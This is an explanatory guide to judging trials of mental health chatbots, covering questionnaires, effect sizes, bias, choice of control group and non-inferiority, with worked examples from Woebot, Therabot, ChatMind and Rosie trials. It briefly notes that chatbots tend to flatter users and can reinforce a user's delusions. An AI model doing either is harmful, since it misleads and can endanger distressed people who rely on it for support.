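# How to run trustworthy evaluations of mental health chatbots

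## What mental health chatbots are and how trials measure benefit

A mental health chatbot is a program that talks, usually by text, with someone who wants relief from distress such as depression or anxiety. Some teach exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy in which people learn to notice and revise unhelpful thoughts and habits. Others mostly ask questions and offer sympathy and advice. Evidence that chatbots reduce symptoms usually comes from randomised trials, experiments that assign people at random to use the chatbot or receive something else.

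### Kinds of chatbot and who uses them

A rule-based chatbot selects its replies from text that people wrote in advance. The version of Woebot that researchers tested in 2017 worked this way. Its conversations followed a decision tree. The user tapped a suggested answer or typed a few words, software sorted the answer into a category, and the category determined the next branch. For example, a user who reported feeling lonely got a sympathetic reply written for lonely users.

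A generative chatbot writes its replies with a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Nobody checks a reply before the user reads it. Some generative chatbots are built for mental health, such as Therabot, which researchers tested for four weeks with 210 American adults who had significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or disordered eating. Others, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are general-purpose, but people also use them for support.

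Most of the trial evidence concerns scripted chatbots. Of the 39 randomised trials in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026), 31 tested chatbots that retrieve prepared replies and eight tested chatbots that generate new ones. However, most people who use chatbots for mental health support use general-purpose ones. In a British poll from late 2025, reported in Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 66% of people who had used a chatbot for this support named a general-purpose one and 29% a specialised one.

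Estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health support depend heavily on the question asked. In February 2026, 10% of American adults said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). About a week later, 16% said they had sought mental health information from one in the past year, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). Use is higher among young people. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) put the share at 19.2% of those aged 12 to 21, about 8.2 million people, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Use is also higher among people in distress. Almost half of generative AI users with severe psychological distress turn to it for help, according to a study covered by Gawel (2026) in *One-third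 of users employ AI for mental health support*.

### The randomised trial and its questionnaires

In a randomised trial, researchers measure everyone's symptoms, randomly assign each person to the chatbot or a comparison group, and measure symptoms again some weeks later. If people chose their own group, those who were more motivated or less ill might favour the chatbot, and the groups would differ from the start. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. In a small trial, though, one group can still be sicker than the other by chance.

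In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) report what they believed was the first randomized trial of a text-only therapeutic chatbot. They recruited 70 students through a university's social media, and a computer drew a number between 0 and 1 for each student. The 34 students with numbers below 0.5 received a link to the chatbot, Woebot, and the other 36 received a link to a government ebook about depression in college. Two to three weeks later, both groups repeated the questionnaires they had answered at the start.

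Two of those questionnaires are common in this field. Of the 39 trials that Sohn and colleagues reviewed, 23 used the PHQ-9, which measures depression, and 21 used the GAD-7, which measures anxiety. On both, people rate how often each of a list of symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from "not at all" (0) to "nearly every day" (3), and the score is the sum of their ratings.

| | PHQ-9 (depression) | GAD-7 (anxiety) |
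|---|---|---|
| Number of symptoms | 9 | 7 |
| Range of total score | 0–27 | 0–21 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | no such band |
| Severe | 20 or more | 15 or more |

A score of 10 is the usual threshold for a probable case on either scale. In *The PHQ-9* (2001), Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams gave their questionnaire to 6,000 patients in American clinics and compared the scores with diagnoses that mental health professionals made by interview. They found that 88% of patients with major depression scored 10 or higher, and 88% of those without it scored lower. Later work mostly supports this. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* (2025) cites a pooled analysis of about 44,500 people in which the threshold identified 88% of cases diagnosed by semi-structured interview, but only 67% to 75% of those diagnosed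 by fully structured interview.

Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006) found in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* that a score of 10 or more on the GAD-7 questionnaire identified 89% of patients with the disorder, while 82% of those without it scored lower. But because generalised anxiety disorder is uncommon, false positives outnumbered true cases, and only 29% of patients who scored 10 or more had it. A trial that enrols people by questionnaire score may therefore include people who don't have the disorder. GAD-7 scores also correlated strongly with scores on a depression questionnaire (0.75, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), so gains on both scales are not fully independent evidence of benefit.

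### Why improvement is not an effect

In the RAND survey, 92% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called the advice somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers warned that this may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users. Even if a good questionnaire showed a real fall in symptoms, that alone would not show that the chatbot caused it.

Many episodes of depression lift without treatment. People also tend to seek help or answer a recruitment advert when they feel unusually bad, so a trial often takes its first measurement when their symptoms are near their worst. Regression to the mean also lowers scores, even in people whose underlying condition is not changing. A score reflects someone's usual level plus chance factors from that fortnight, such as a quarrel, a run of bad nights or a box ticked carelessly. A trial that admits only people with high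 scores takes in many whose scores were raised by chance. On average, chance no longer raises their scores at the next measurement, so the group's score drops.

The size of the drop is easy to estimate. If r is the correlation between a first and second measurement, people who first scored x will on average score about

$$\text{mean} + r \times (x - \text{mean})$$

the second time, where the mean is that of the whole population from which they came. When Spitzer and colleagues gave patients their anxiety items twice within about a week, the agreement between the two scores was 0.83. Suppose that a population averages 5 and a trial selects people who score 15. Their expected average a week later is 5 + 0.83 × 10, or 13.3, a fall of 1.7 points with no treatment. Over a longer gap the correlation weakens and the fall grows. With r at 0.6, the average would drop to 11.

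Both groups in a randomised trial regress alike, so the fall cancels out when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's. (For this reason regression is a weak explanation for the larger benefits that chatbot trials report among people with worse symptoms, although Sohn and colleagues suggest that it may play a part. Their figures already compare one group with another.)

Anxiety fell significantly among students who completed the Woebot trial, but it fell in both the chatbot group and the group given educational material to read, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Had they followed only the Woebot users, they could have reported that the chatbot relieved anxiety. They took the shared improvement as a sign that reading educational material helps. It may, but natural recovery and regression to the mean would produce the same pattern,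 and the trial had no untreated group that could separate these explanations. The students' starting scores were high enough to regress substantially. They averaged 18 to 19 out of 21, well above the 14.4 that Spitzer and colleagues recorded among patients with diagnosed anxiety disorder, which is strange for a supposedly nonclinical sample.

An invented trial makes the arithmetic plain. Both groups start with an average of 16 on the PHQ-9.

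| | Start | End | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot group | 16 | 10 | 6 points (37.5%) |
| Comparison group | 16 | 12 | 4 points (25%) |
| Effect of the chatbot | | | 2 points |

Depression scores fell by 37.5% among chatbot users and by 25% among people without the chatbot. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the two groups, which is 2 points on the questionnaire. Two thirds of the users' improvement would have happened anyway, though a company could truthfully announce the full 37.5%. By the questionnaire's severity bands, both groups began as moderately severe and ended as moderate.

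### Hedges' g

Trials use different questionnaires, and 2 points on a 27-point scale is not the same thing as 2 points on a 21-point one. To compare results, researchers divide the difference between the groups by the spread of scores. The usual version for chatbot trials is Hedges' g:

$$g = J \times \frac{M_{\text{comparison}} - M_{\text{chatbot}}}{s}, \qquad J \approx 1 - \frac{3}{4N - 9}$$

M stands for a group's average score at the end, and N for the total number of participants. The spread, s, is the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical person's score lies from the group's average), pooled across the two groups:

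$$s = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1 - 1)s_1^2 + (n_2 - 1)s_2^2}{n_1 + n_2 - 2}}$$

where n and s with a subscript are each group's size and standard deviation. J corrects a slight tendency of small samples to exaggerate. With this ordering, a positive g favours the chatbot, because lower scores mean fewer symptoms.

If the standard deviation in the invented trial is 5, the uncorrected figure is (12 − 10) / 5 = 0.4. With 50 people in each group, J is 0.992 and g is 0.397. With 10 in each, J is 0.958 and g is 0.383, so the correction matters little outside very small trials. By convention, researchers call 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of about 0.4 means the average chatbot user ends up better off than about 66% of the comparison group, though the two groups still overlap a great deal.

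The spread of scores matters as much as the difference between groups, because the standardized effect size is the difference divided by the standard deviation. Among the students assigned to Woebot, PHQ-9 scores at the start had a standard deviation of 6.65, so a 2-point difference gives an effect size of 0.30. In a trial that admits only a narrow band of severity, the standard deviation might be 4, and the same 2-point benefit to patients would give an effect size of 0.5.

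The Woebot result for depression was close to the invented one. The Woebot group finished at 11.14 on the PHQ-9 and the ebook group at 13.67. Fitzpatrick and colleagues reported an effect size of 0.44, using Cohen's d, which is Hedges' g without the small-sample correction.

### Confidence intervals

If researchers repeated the invented trial with different volunteers, the difference would not be exactly 2 points. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. Researchers usually calculate it as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is the typical amount by which the estimate would vary from one repetition to the next. If they repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

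With 50 people per group and a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of the difference is 5 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 1 point. The interval therefore runs from 0.04 to 3.96, so the data are about as consistent with almost no benefit as with a benefit of nearly 4 points. With 200 people per group, the interval narrows to between 1.0 and 3.0. With 35 per group, about the size of the Woebot trial, it runs from −0.3 to 4.3, which includes zero, or no benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, a trial needs about 100 people per group, or fewer if the analysis adjusts for starting scores.

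The Woebot trial detected a 2.5-point difference in depression, but the estimate was imprecise. The published standard errors imply an interval of roughly 0.4 to 4.6 points.

### The Cochrane risk-of-bias tool

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If a trial's design biases the result, adding participants makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. To judge the risk of bias, reviewers commonly use a checklist from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The current version, RoB 2, has five domains, and reviewers rate each as low risk, some concerns or high risk. A high rating in any one domain makes the overall rating high. The Woebot trial illustrates all five domains.

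1. The randomisation process: whether chance really made the assignment, and whether anyone could foresee or steer it. Here a computer did the work, and this part looks sound.
2. Deviations from the intended interventions: whether people received what the researchers planned, and whether the analysis kept them in their assigned groups. Woebot users checked in about 12 times each, but nobody could tell how much of the ebook the other students had read.
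3. Missing outcome data: 31% of the ebook group gave no data at the end, against 9% of the Woebot group.
4. Measurement of the outcome: students rated their own symptoms, and they knew whether they had been talking to a chatbot or reading.
5. Selection of the reported result: whether researchers could have picked the most flattering of several analyses. The safeguard is a public plan that they file beforehand. The Woebot trial had no public registration, on the ground that its participants were nonclinical, although 46% of them scored in the moderately severe or severe range for depression.

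Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of the 39 trials they reviewed at high risk of bias overall, most often because of how the trials measured outcomes. A high rating means a flaw could have distorted the result, but it doesn't indicate in which direction or by how much. The rating tool also has no domain for who paid for a trial or whether the comparison was fair.

Bias can enter at each stage of a trial, starting with the choice of comparison group, because a chatbot will look better against a waiting list than against another treatment. The investigators may have a stake in the product. Participants may drop out or stop using the chatbot, and those who remain report their own symptoms, knowing what they received and perhaps expecting it to work. Trials with disappointing results may never be published, which inflates the average benefit across published trials. The chatbot in the trial may differ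 from the one people now use. Trials may also fail to record harms, especially rare ones such as a chatbot reinforcing a user's delusions, which a trial of a few hundred people could easily miss.

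## Choosing what the chatbot is compared with

A trial's result depends as much on what the comparison group receives as on the chatbot. The Woebot trial gave the students in its comparison group an ebook. The chatbot might have looked better if they had received nothing, and worse if they had seen a therapist. Both results would have been correct answers to different questions.

### Kinds of comparison group

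| Comparison group | Question the trial can answer | Influences left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list: the chatbot, but after the trial | Is using the chatbot now better than expecting it later? | Attention, time spent, hope, and any tendency to put off change while waiting |
| No treatment: questionnaires only | Is the chatbot better than nothing? | Attention, time spent, hope, and disappointment at getting nothing |
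| Usual care: whatever help people would get anyway | Does the chatbot improve on existing care? | Extra attention and hope; differences in the care that people receive |
| Information or attention: reading material, regular check-ins | Does the chatbot do more than reading or human contact? | How engaging and credible each option seems; any real benefit of the material |
| Sham app: a similar app without the therapeutic techniques | Do the techniques matter? | Users guessing which app they have; any real benefit of the sham |
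| General-purpose chatbot | Does a purpose-built chatbot add anything to a free one? | Whether either of them works |
| Human therapy | Can the chatbot match a therapist? | Differences in time, setting and expectations; whether the therapy worked in this trial |

All of these comparisons control for natural recovery and regression to the mean. They differ in how they handle the general effects of taking part, such as getting attention, reflecting on one's mood and hoping to improve. A user may not care whether relief comes from CBT exercises or from having somewhere to type at night, but the source matters to a health service that could hand out a leaflet instead, and to anyone judging a developer's claim that the exercises work.

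Usual care can mean regular appointments and antidepressants in one trial and almost nothing in another. Unless the investigators describe the care, readers cannot tell what the chatbot was compared with.

A sham chatbot is hard to build because a conversation has no obvious inert version. In a drug trial, a placebo pill looks like the drug but contains none of it. A sham chatbot that listens sympathetically but teaches no CBT may still relieve some distress. The trial would then give a fair estimate of what the CBT adds but understate the whole chatbot's benefit to users.

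Human therapy is the most expensive comparison, because therapists have to treat everyone in the group. Even so, a large 2025 trial assigned 995 distressed university students to AI, face-to-face therapy or a control group, according to ReachMD, a medical news outlet.

### How much waiting lists inflate effects

Most of the evidence on this comes from psychotherapy for depression. Furukawa, Noma and colleagues (2014), in *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials*, combined 49 trials of CBT with 2,730 participants. (A nocebo is something inert that makes people worse because of what they expect.) The odds of responding, which usually means that a person's symptom score fell by at least half, were 2.9 times as high for people offered no treatment as for people on a waiting list for therapy (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.7).

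That estimate was fragile. There were too few high-quality trials for the researchers to check whether it held in those alone, and the difference was no longer significant once they tried to adjust for unpublished results.

*Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials* (Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues, 2021) covered 123 trials with 12,596 participants. Waiting lists were again the weakest comparison. Compared with being on a waiting list, the odds of responding were 1.93 times as high with no treatment (interval 1.30 to 2.86), 2.03 times as high with a psychological placebo, meaning contact without the techniques under test, and 2.66 times as high with a placebo pill. The differences in response rates are smaller than these ratios may suggest. In depression trials, about 16% of people on waiting lists respond, so the ratios imply response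 rates of about 27% with no treatment, 28% with a psychological placebo and 34% with a placebo pill.

Usual care is a tougher comparison than a waiting list. Across 333 trials of psychotherapy for depression, with 41,480 participants, treatment beat waiting lists by an average Hedges' g of 0.95 and usual care by 0.63. The gap of about 0.3 remained significant among trials at low risk of bias and after an adjustment for unpublished results.

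These trials all involved some human support. Chatbots are more like computerised CBT, in which software delivers the lessons, and the gap there looks at least as wide. *Is computerised CBT really helpful for adult depression?* pooled earlier trials and reported an average effect of 0.63 (moderate by the usual conventions) in nine comparisons with waiting lists and 0.23 (small) in seven comparisons with usual care.

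### What indirect comparisons can establish

Researchers seldom assign people at random between two kinds of comparison group. Only three of the 333 trials had both a waiting list and a usual-care group. Most of the evidence about waiting lists is therefore indirect. Furukawa's and Michopoulos's teams both used network meta-analysis, which links trials through a treatment that they share. If some trials compare CBT with a waiting list and others compare it with no treatment, then

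$$\text{OR}_{\text{no treatment vs waiting list}} = \frac{\text{OR}_{\text{CBT vs waiting list}}}{\text{OR}_{\text{CBT vs no treatment}}}$$

where OR is the odds ratio for responding. If CBT multiplies the odds by six against a waiting list and by three against no treatment, people with no treatment must have twice the odds of people on a waiting list.

The division is valid only if the two sets of trials are alike in everything else that affects the result, and they are not entirely alike. In the set of 333, trials with waiting lists more often recruited from the general community and more often tested guided self-help than trials with usual care did. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for these differences, but adjustment can't account for what the investigators did not record, such as how eager the volunteers were. Michopoulos and colleagues found no significant disagreement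 between the direct and indirect evidence in their network. This is only mildly reassuring, because tests for such disagreement often miss it.

The indirect evidence is better at showing that the gap exists than at explaining it. The leading explanation is that people who expect treatment soon put off other steps that might help, such as seeing a doctor, taking up exercise or confronting a problem at work. If this is right, waiting lists should inflate effects by reducing improvement in the comparison group, without affecting the people in treatment. The results of the 333 trials fit this explanation. People in treatment improved by about the same amount in waiting-list trials (1.52 standard deviations) as in usual-care trials (1.44), while people on waiting lists improved by 0.37 and people in usual care by 0.64.

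However, usual care includes treatment. People who see a doctor and take antidepressants ought to improve more than people who do neither, even if nobody on a waiting list postpones anything. The difference in improvement between the two groups was also no longer significant after adjustment for publication bias. The most direct evidence on postponement comes from comparing waiting lists with no treatment, which gave an odds ratio of 1.93, with an interval starting at 1.30.

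Disappointment is another proposed cause. People who join a trial hoping for a new treatment and don't get it may feel let down and rate their symptoms as worse. This could inflate the treatment's apparent effect in any trial where the alternative is unattractive. But it doesn't explain well why waiting lists are the weakest comparison. People who will never get the treatment have more to be disappointed about than people who will get it in two months, so if disappointment were the main cause, the weakest comparison should be a group that gets no treatment at all.

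To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a waiting list or no treatment and record what each group did about its problems during the study.

Waiting lists are also not a fixed standard of comparison, even among chatbot trials, because the people on them improve by different amounts. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* reports a trial of Woebot and Tinnibot, a chatbot for people with ringing in the ears. Over two months, depression scores in its waiting-list group barely changed, going from 9.29 to 9.64 on the PHQ-9. In the Therabot trial, the waiting-list group improved by 4.22 points in eight weeks. That trial had selected people with marked symptoms, so regression to the mean alone would predict a bigger fall in their scores.

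### The case for waiting lists

Investigators defend waiting lists on ethical grounds. People who volunteer for a trial of a depression treatment are often suffering, and a waiting list still lets everyone have the treatment eventually. Waiting lists also make recruitment easier and give the comparison group a reason to stay until the end.

This argument partly assumes that the chatbot works, which the trial is supposed to find out. If it doesn't work, people on the waiting list lose nothing by never getting it. If promising treatment later slows people's recovery, the waiting list does some harm. Investigators can also offer the chatbot at the end to any other comparison group, including one given an ebook or another app, which would at least have had something to work with during the trial.

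A more practical defence of waiting-list controls is that many patients do wait. In *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a National Elf Service commentary on the Therabot trial, the researcher Robert Meadows cites the head of a British mental health trust, who told the BBC that waits for psychological therapy now exceed a year. The choice these patients face can fairly be described as a chatbot or nothing yet. But they can try whatever they like while they wait, and the free alternative is now a general-purpose chatbot, which most British users of chatbots for mental health support already choose. A trial that stops its waiting-list group from using one compares the product with a situation that is becoming less common.

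Waiting lists also limit how long a trial can run. The comparison ends once the people on the waiting list receive the chatbot, and few investigators would make distressed people wait a year. This makes it hard to establish whether any benefit lasts.

Cost is probably a large part of their appeal. The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

where d is the true effect size. With n people in each group, the standard error of the effect size is about √(2/n). To be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed effect has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed effects scatter around the true one, and for 80% of them to clear that bar the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives the formula.

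Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of participants a trial needs. Detecting an effect of 0.5 takes about 63 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 392. For computerised CBT, a trial needs about 40 people per group to detect the effect of 0.63 against a waiting list, but about 297 to detect the effect of 0.23 against usual care. The waiting-list trial is tempting because a developer with money for 100 participants can afford only that one, and it is also more likely to produce an impressive result.

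Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is defensible as a first test, because there is little point in paying for a bigger trial if the chatbot cannot beat that. But it is a mistake to read the result as the benefit patients should expect over whatever else they might have done.

### Therabot against a waiting list

Therabot is the best-known example. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues at Dartmouth College trained it on simulated conversations between therapists and patients. They recruited 210 participants through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to a summary by C4TBH, the Dartmouth research centre where Heinz and Jacobson work. Depression was the most common problem (142 people), followed by generalised anxiety (116) and disordered eating (89), and many had more than one.

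According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), 106 people got Therabot, with daily prompts to use it for four weeks and unprompted access for four more. The other 104 got it after eight weeks. Only seven people withdrew or dropped out. National Elf Service gives the average improvement in depression among both groups, in points on the PHQ-9:

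| | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot group | 6.13 | 7.93 |
| Waiting list | 2.63 | 4.22 |
| Difference | 3.50 | 3.71 |

The other outcomes also favoured Therabot. At four weeks, the effect size was 0.84 for anxiety (interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.82 for concerns about weight (0.26 to 1.37). Both effects are large, but the intervals range from small to very large.

The public mostly heard a different number, the 51% average reduction in symptoms that Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported for people with depression. That figure is the change within users. Their score fell by 7.93 points, so a 51% reduction implies a starting score of about 15.5. If the waiting list started at the same level, its score fell by about 27% over the same eight weeks. The difference between the groups would then be about 24 percentage points,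 slightly less than half the announced figure. The announcement gave no waiting-list results for depression or anxiety.

The choice of comparison also affects whether the benefit looks clinically meaningful. Heinz and colleagues noted that a fall of 5 points or more on the PHQ-9 is clinically meaningful. Therabot users' scores fell by more than 5 points on average, but the difference between their improvement and the waiting list's was smaller than that. The 5-point threshold is for change in one person, however, so it does not strictly apply to a difference between groups.

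Jacobson went further in the announcement, calling the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". The trial didn't assign any participants to a therapist, so the claim depends on results from other trials with other patients. It has some support, since psychotherapy for depression also beats waiting lists by a large margin (an average effect size of 0.95). But people who volunteer to try an app may differ from people who seek out a therapist, and only a trial that included both treatments would show whether they work equally well for the same people. C4TBH itself recommends that future research use an active control and compare the chatbot with in-person therapy of the same length.

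*Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a letter in MindSite News, objected that the trial compared people using Therabot with people doing nothing. Its writer chairs a psychotherapy advocacy group and so has a stake in the matter, but the objection is sound. Therabot users averaged about six hours typing about their problems. They also got daily reminders, and staff who reviewed the conversations sometimes contacted them. Any of this might help a depressed person, whatever the quality of the chatbot's replies. The investigators did plan for staff to contact both groups equally where possible, which reduces one of these differences.

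Comparing psychotherapy with a waiting list rather than usual care inflates its measured effect by about 0.3. If the waiting list inflated Therabot's effect on anxiety by the same amount, the corrected effect would be a little over 0.5 instead of 0.84, which would still be worthwhile. This correction is guesswork, because the 0.3 comes from trials of human-supported treatment for depression, and the figures for computerised CBT suggest that the effect of software may shrink proportionally more.

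### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a purpose-built chatbot does better than a general-purpose one. Their pilot trial had three groups. One used ChatMind, a generative chatbot that follows solution-focused brief therapy, in which people set goals and look for small steps towards them rather than analysing the origins of a problem. Another used ChatGPT and was told to talk to it about whatever was bothering them. Both were supposed to hold nine conversations in three weeks. The third group only filled in questionnaires and was told not to use any chatbot for psychological help during that time. The investigators call it an assessment-only group, but it was in practice a waiting list, because they gave its members access to ChatMind afterwards.

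The analysis covered 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. There were 44 in the ChatMind group, 60 in the ChatGPT group and 43 in the waiting group. On the PHQ-9, the ChatMind group improved by 2.67 points more than the waiting group (effect size 0.47), and the ChatGPT group by 2.47 points more (0.44). Both differences were statistically significant, but ChatMind's was only narrowly so after correction for multiple tests, and the investigators treated the ChatGPT comparison as exploratory and did not correct it. Anxiety, well-being and a different depression scale showed no significant differences. Both PHQ-9 differences were smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that the investigators cite as the smallest difference that matters to patients.

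The difference between the two chatbots was 0.19 points in ChatMind's favour, an effect size of 0.03. If the trial had compared ChatMind only with the waiting group, its makers could have reported a moderate benefit from structured AI therapy. The ChatGPT group's similar result suggests that the structure may have contributed little or nothing to that benefit. Any benefit could have come from conversing with a capable language model, from the routine of nine sessions, or from whatever kept the waiting group from doing better.

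But the trial did not show that the two chatbots are equally good. The interval for the difference runs from 0.46 in favour of ChatMind to 0.39 in favour of ChatGPT. Its width implies that the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 or more, which would be remarkably large for two chatbots. The investigators had planned for an effect of 1.24, taken from a trial of therapy with a human, and estimated from simulations that detecting it would take 16 people per group. They said that power to detect smaller effects was not a priority in a pilot. By the formula above, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two chatbots would take almost 1,600 people per group. Also, 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all their sessions, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group, so the result could have come from ChatMind being more helpful but more tedious to use.

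### A maternal health chatbot against children's books

The longest of these trials tested Rosie, a generative chatbot that offers pregnant women and new mothers information rather than therapy. An earlier pilot study, *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, describes an app that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development. Its makers hoped that reliable information would improve the health, including the mental health, of mothers from racial and ethnic minorities.

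*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) describes the trial, whose results appeared in *JAMA Network Open*. It enrolled 400 people who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got the chatbot Rosie and earned 50 cents per question they asked, up to $45. The others joined a book club that sent them a children's book each month and offered optional contact with the study's staff. According to Veeva's *Rosie the Chatbot*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, mothers in the book club were to read the books with their babies, or by themselves if they were still pregnant.

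After 12 months the chatbot had made no detectable difference to anxiety or depression. Rosie users scored 0.10 points higher than book club participants on the GAD-7 (interval −0.77 to 0.96) and 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9 (−1.05 to 0.59). The groups also did not differ in emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, contraception or sleep. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, Rosie users reported 40% more pregnancy complications, which the investigators thought might reflect greater awareness of symptoms, imbalance between the groups or chance.

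These intervals are much narrower than those in the ChatMind trial, and they nearly rule out an average benefit of more than about one point on either scale. However, the participants had little room to improve. The trial did not require them to have symptoms, and their median starting scores were 2 out of 21 for anxiety and 3 out of 27 for depression, both below the mild range. Someone who starts at 3 cannot improve by 3.5 points. The estimate is much less precise for the few participants who were seriously distressed. The ratio of moderate-to-severe depression between the groups was 1.28, with an interval from 0.70 to 2.36, which is compatible with a 30% reduction or with more than a doubling.

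The Therabot and Rosie trials differed not only in what they compared the chatbot with, but also in the chatbot's purpose, the participants' symptoms and the length of follow-up. We therefore can't conclude that Therabot's benefit would disappear if it were compared with a book club. The Rosie result is good evidence that giving mostly well mothers health information by chatbot does not improve their average mood, but we can learn little from it about therapy for depressed people.

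*Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial of the Spanish-language version, which assigned 30 women to the chatbot or the book club for three months. Among Rosie users, anxiety fell by 2 points and scores on a stress questionnaire fell by 12.2. Both changes were statistically significant, but the differences from the book club were not. Norell and colleagues wrote of "preliminary promise" for reducing anxiety and stress, but the only evidence for it is the change within users. With 15 people per group, the trial had little chance of detecting an effect size smaller than 1.

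The investigators also suggest that the book club may have helped, through enjoyment, time with the baby and a sense of support. This is the standard objection to active controls, and Norell, who also led the larger trial, raised it there too. It is a fair reason not to conclude that a chatbot has no effect just because it did no better than something pleasant. But the objection hardly matters to a health service choosing what to offer new mothers, which would want to know if monthly picture books improve mood as much as a chatbot does.

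### Non-inferiority trials

A chatbot that costs much less than a therapist need not be better than one. It may be enough that it is not much worse, and investigators can test this with a non-inferiority trial. Before the trial they set a margin, M, which is the largest shortfall they would accept. Afterwards they estimate how much worse the chatbot group's average score is than the therapy group's, and the chatbot passes if

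$$(\text{average}_{\text{chatbot}} - \text{average}_{\text{therapy}}) + 1.96 \times \text{standard error} < M$$

Suppose that chatbot users finish 0.5 points worse on the PHQ-9 than the comparison group, with an interval from 0.9 points better to 1.9 points worse. The chatbot passes if the margin is 2 points and fails if it is 1.5. Because the choice of margin can change the result, researchers have to publish the margin before anyone sees the data, and they need to justify it.

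The ChatMind trial shows how a margin can be too generous. Its interval for the difference from ChatGPT extended to 2.20 points in ChatGPT's favour, so ChatMind would have counted as non-inferior with a margin of 2.5 points, although the trial was not designed to test this. ChatGPT's estimated advantage over the waiting group was only 2.47 points, so a product that did nothing for depression would also have been within that margin. To avoid this, investigators can set the margin at a fraction of the benefit that the standard treatment has reliably shown over a fair comparison. If therapy beats usual care by about 0.6 standard deviations and the chatbot should keep at least half of that benefit, the margin is 0.3 standard deviations.

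A strict margin does not help if the standard treatment fails in the trial itself. Two equally ineffective treatments produce the same average result, so each passes as non-inferior to the other. On the Rosie figures, with a margin of 1.5 points on the PHQ-9, the chatbot and a monthly children's book are each non-inferior to the other, but this does not show that either treats depression. The same could happen in a trial against human therapy if the therapists were poorly trained, the sessions too few or the participants barely ill. Anything that makes the two groups more alike, such as patients skipping their therapy sessions, pulls the difference towards zero. A poorly run trial can therefore help the chatbot pass, although sloppiness normally makes it harder to show a benefit.

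The best safeguard is a third group that receives no treatment or usual care. If therapy clearly beats that group, the trial was able to detect a benefit, and a chatbot result within the margin is credible evidence that the chatbot is not much worse than therapy. Such a trial needs many participants. When the two treatments are equally effective, the sample-size formula applies with the margin in place of d, so a margin of 0.3 needs about 175 people per group and a margin of 0.2 needs about 392, before allowing for dropout.

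## When the people testing a chatbot have a stake in it

A comparison with human therapy is fair only if the investigators give the therapy a proper chance. In chatbot research the investigators have often built the chatbot or work for the company that did. Fitzpatrick and colleagues listed Woebot Labs as one of their two affiliations when they published the first Woebot trial. X2 AI paid for a 2017 trial of its chatbot Tess, according to the trial's entry in ISRCTN, a public trial registry, titled *Using psychological artificial intelligence (Tess) to relieve symptoms of depression and anxiety*. Fulmer, Joerin and colleagues (2018) listed X2 AI among their affiliations in *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, who evaluated an early chatbot prototype in 2026, all work at Spring Health, a mental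 health technology company.

People with a stake in a result can still get it right. Nearly all the evidence on how far a stake tends to shift results comes from psychotherapy research, where the question is an old one.

### Allegiance and financial interest

Researcher allegiance is an investigator's belief in, or attachment to, one of the treatments being tested. A financial interest is the chance to gain or lose money through a salary, shares, royalties or research funding. Company founders usually have both, but a person can have one without the other. The Dartmouth team wrote the example conversations on which it trained Therabot, according to Fortune (2025). That would count as allegiance even if nobody on the team earned money from the product. A contractor who runs a company's trial may have a financial interest but no allegiance to the product.

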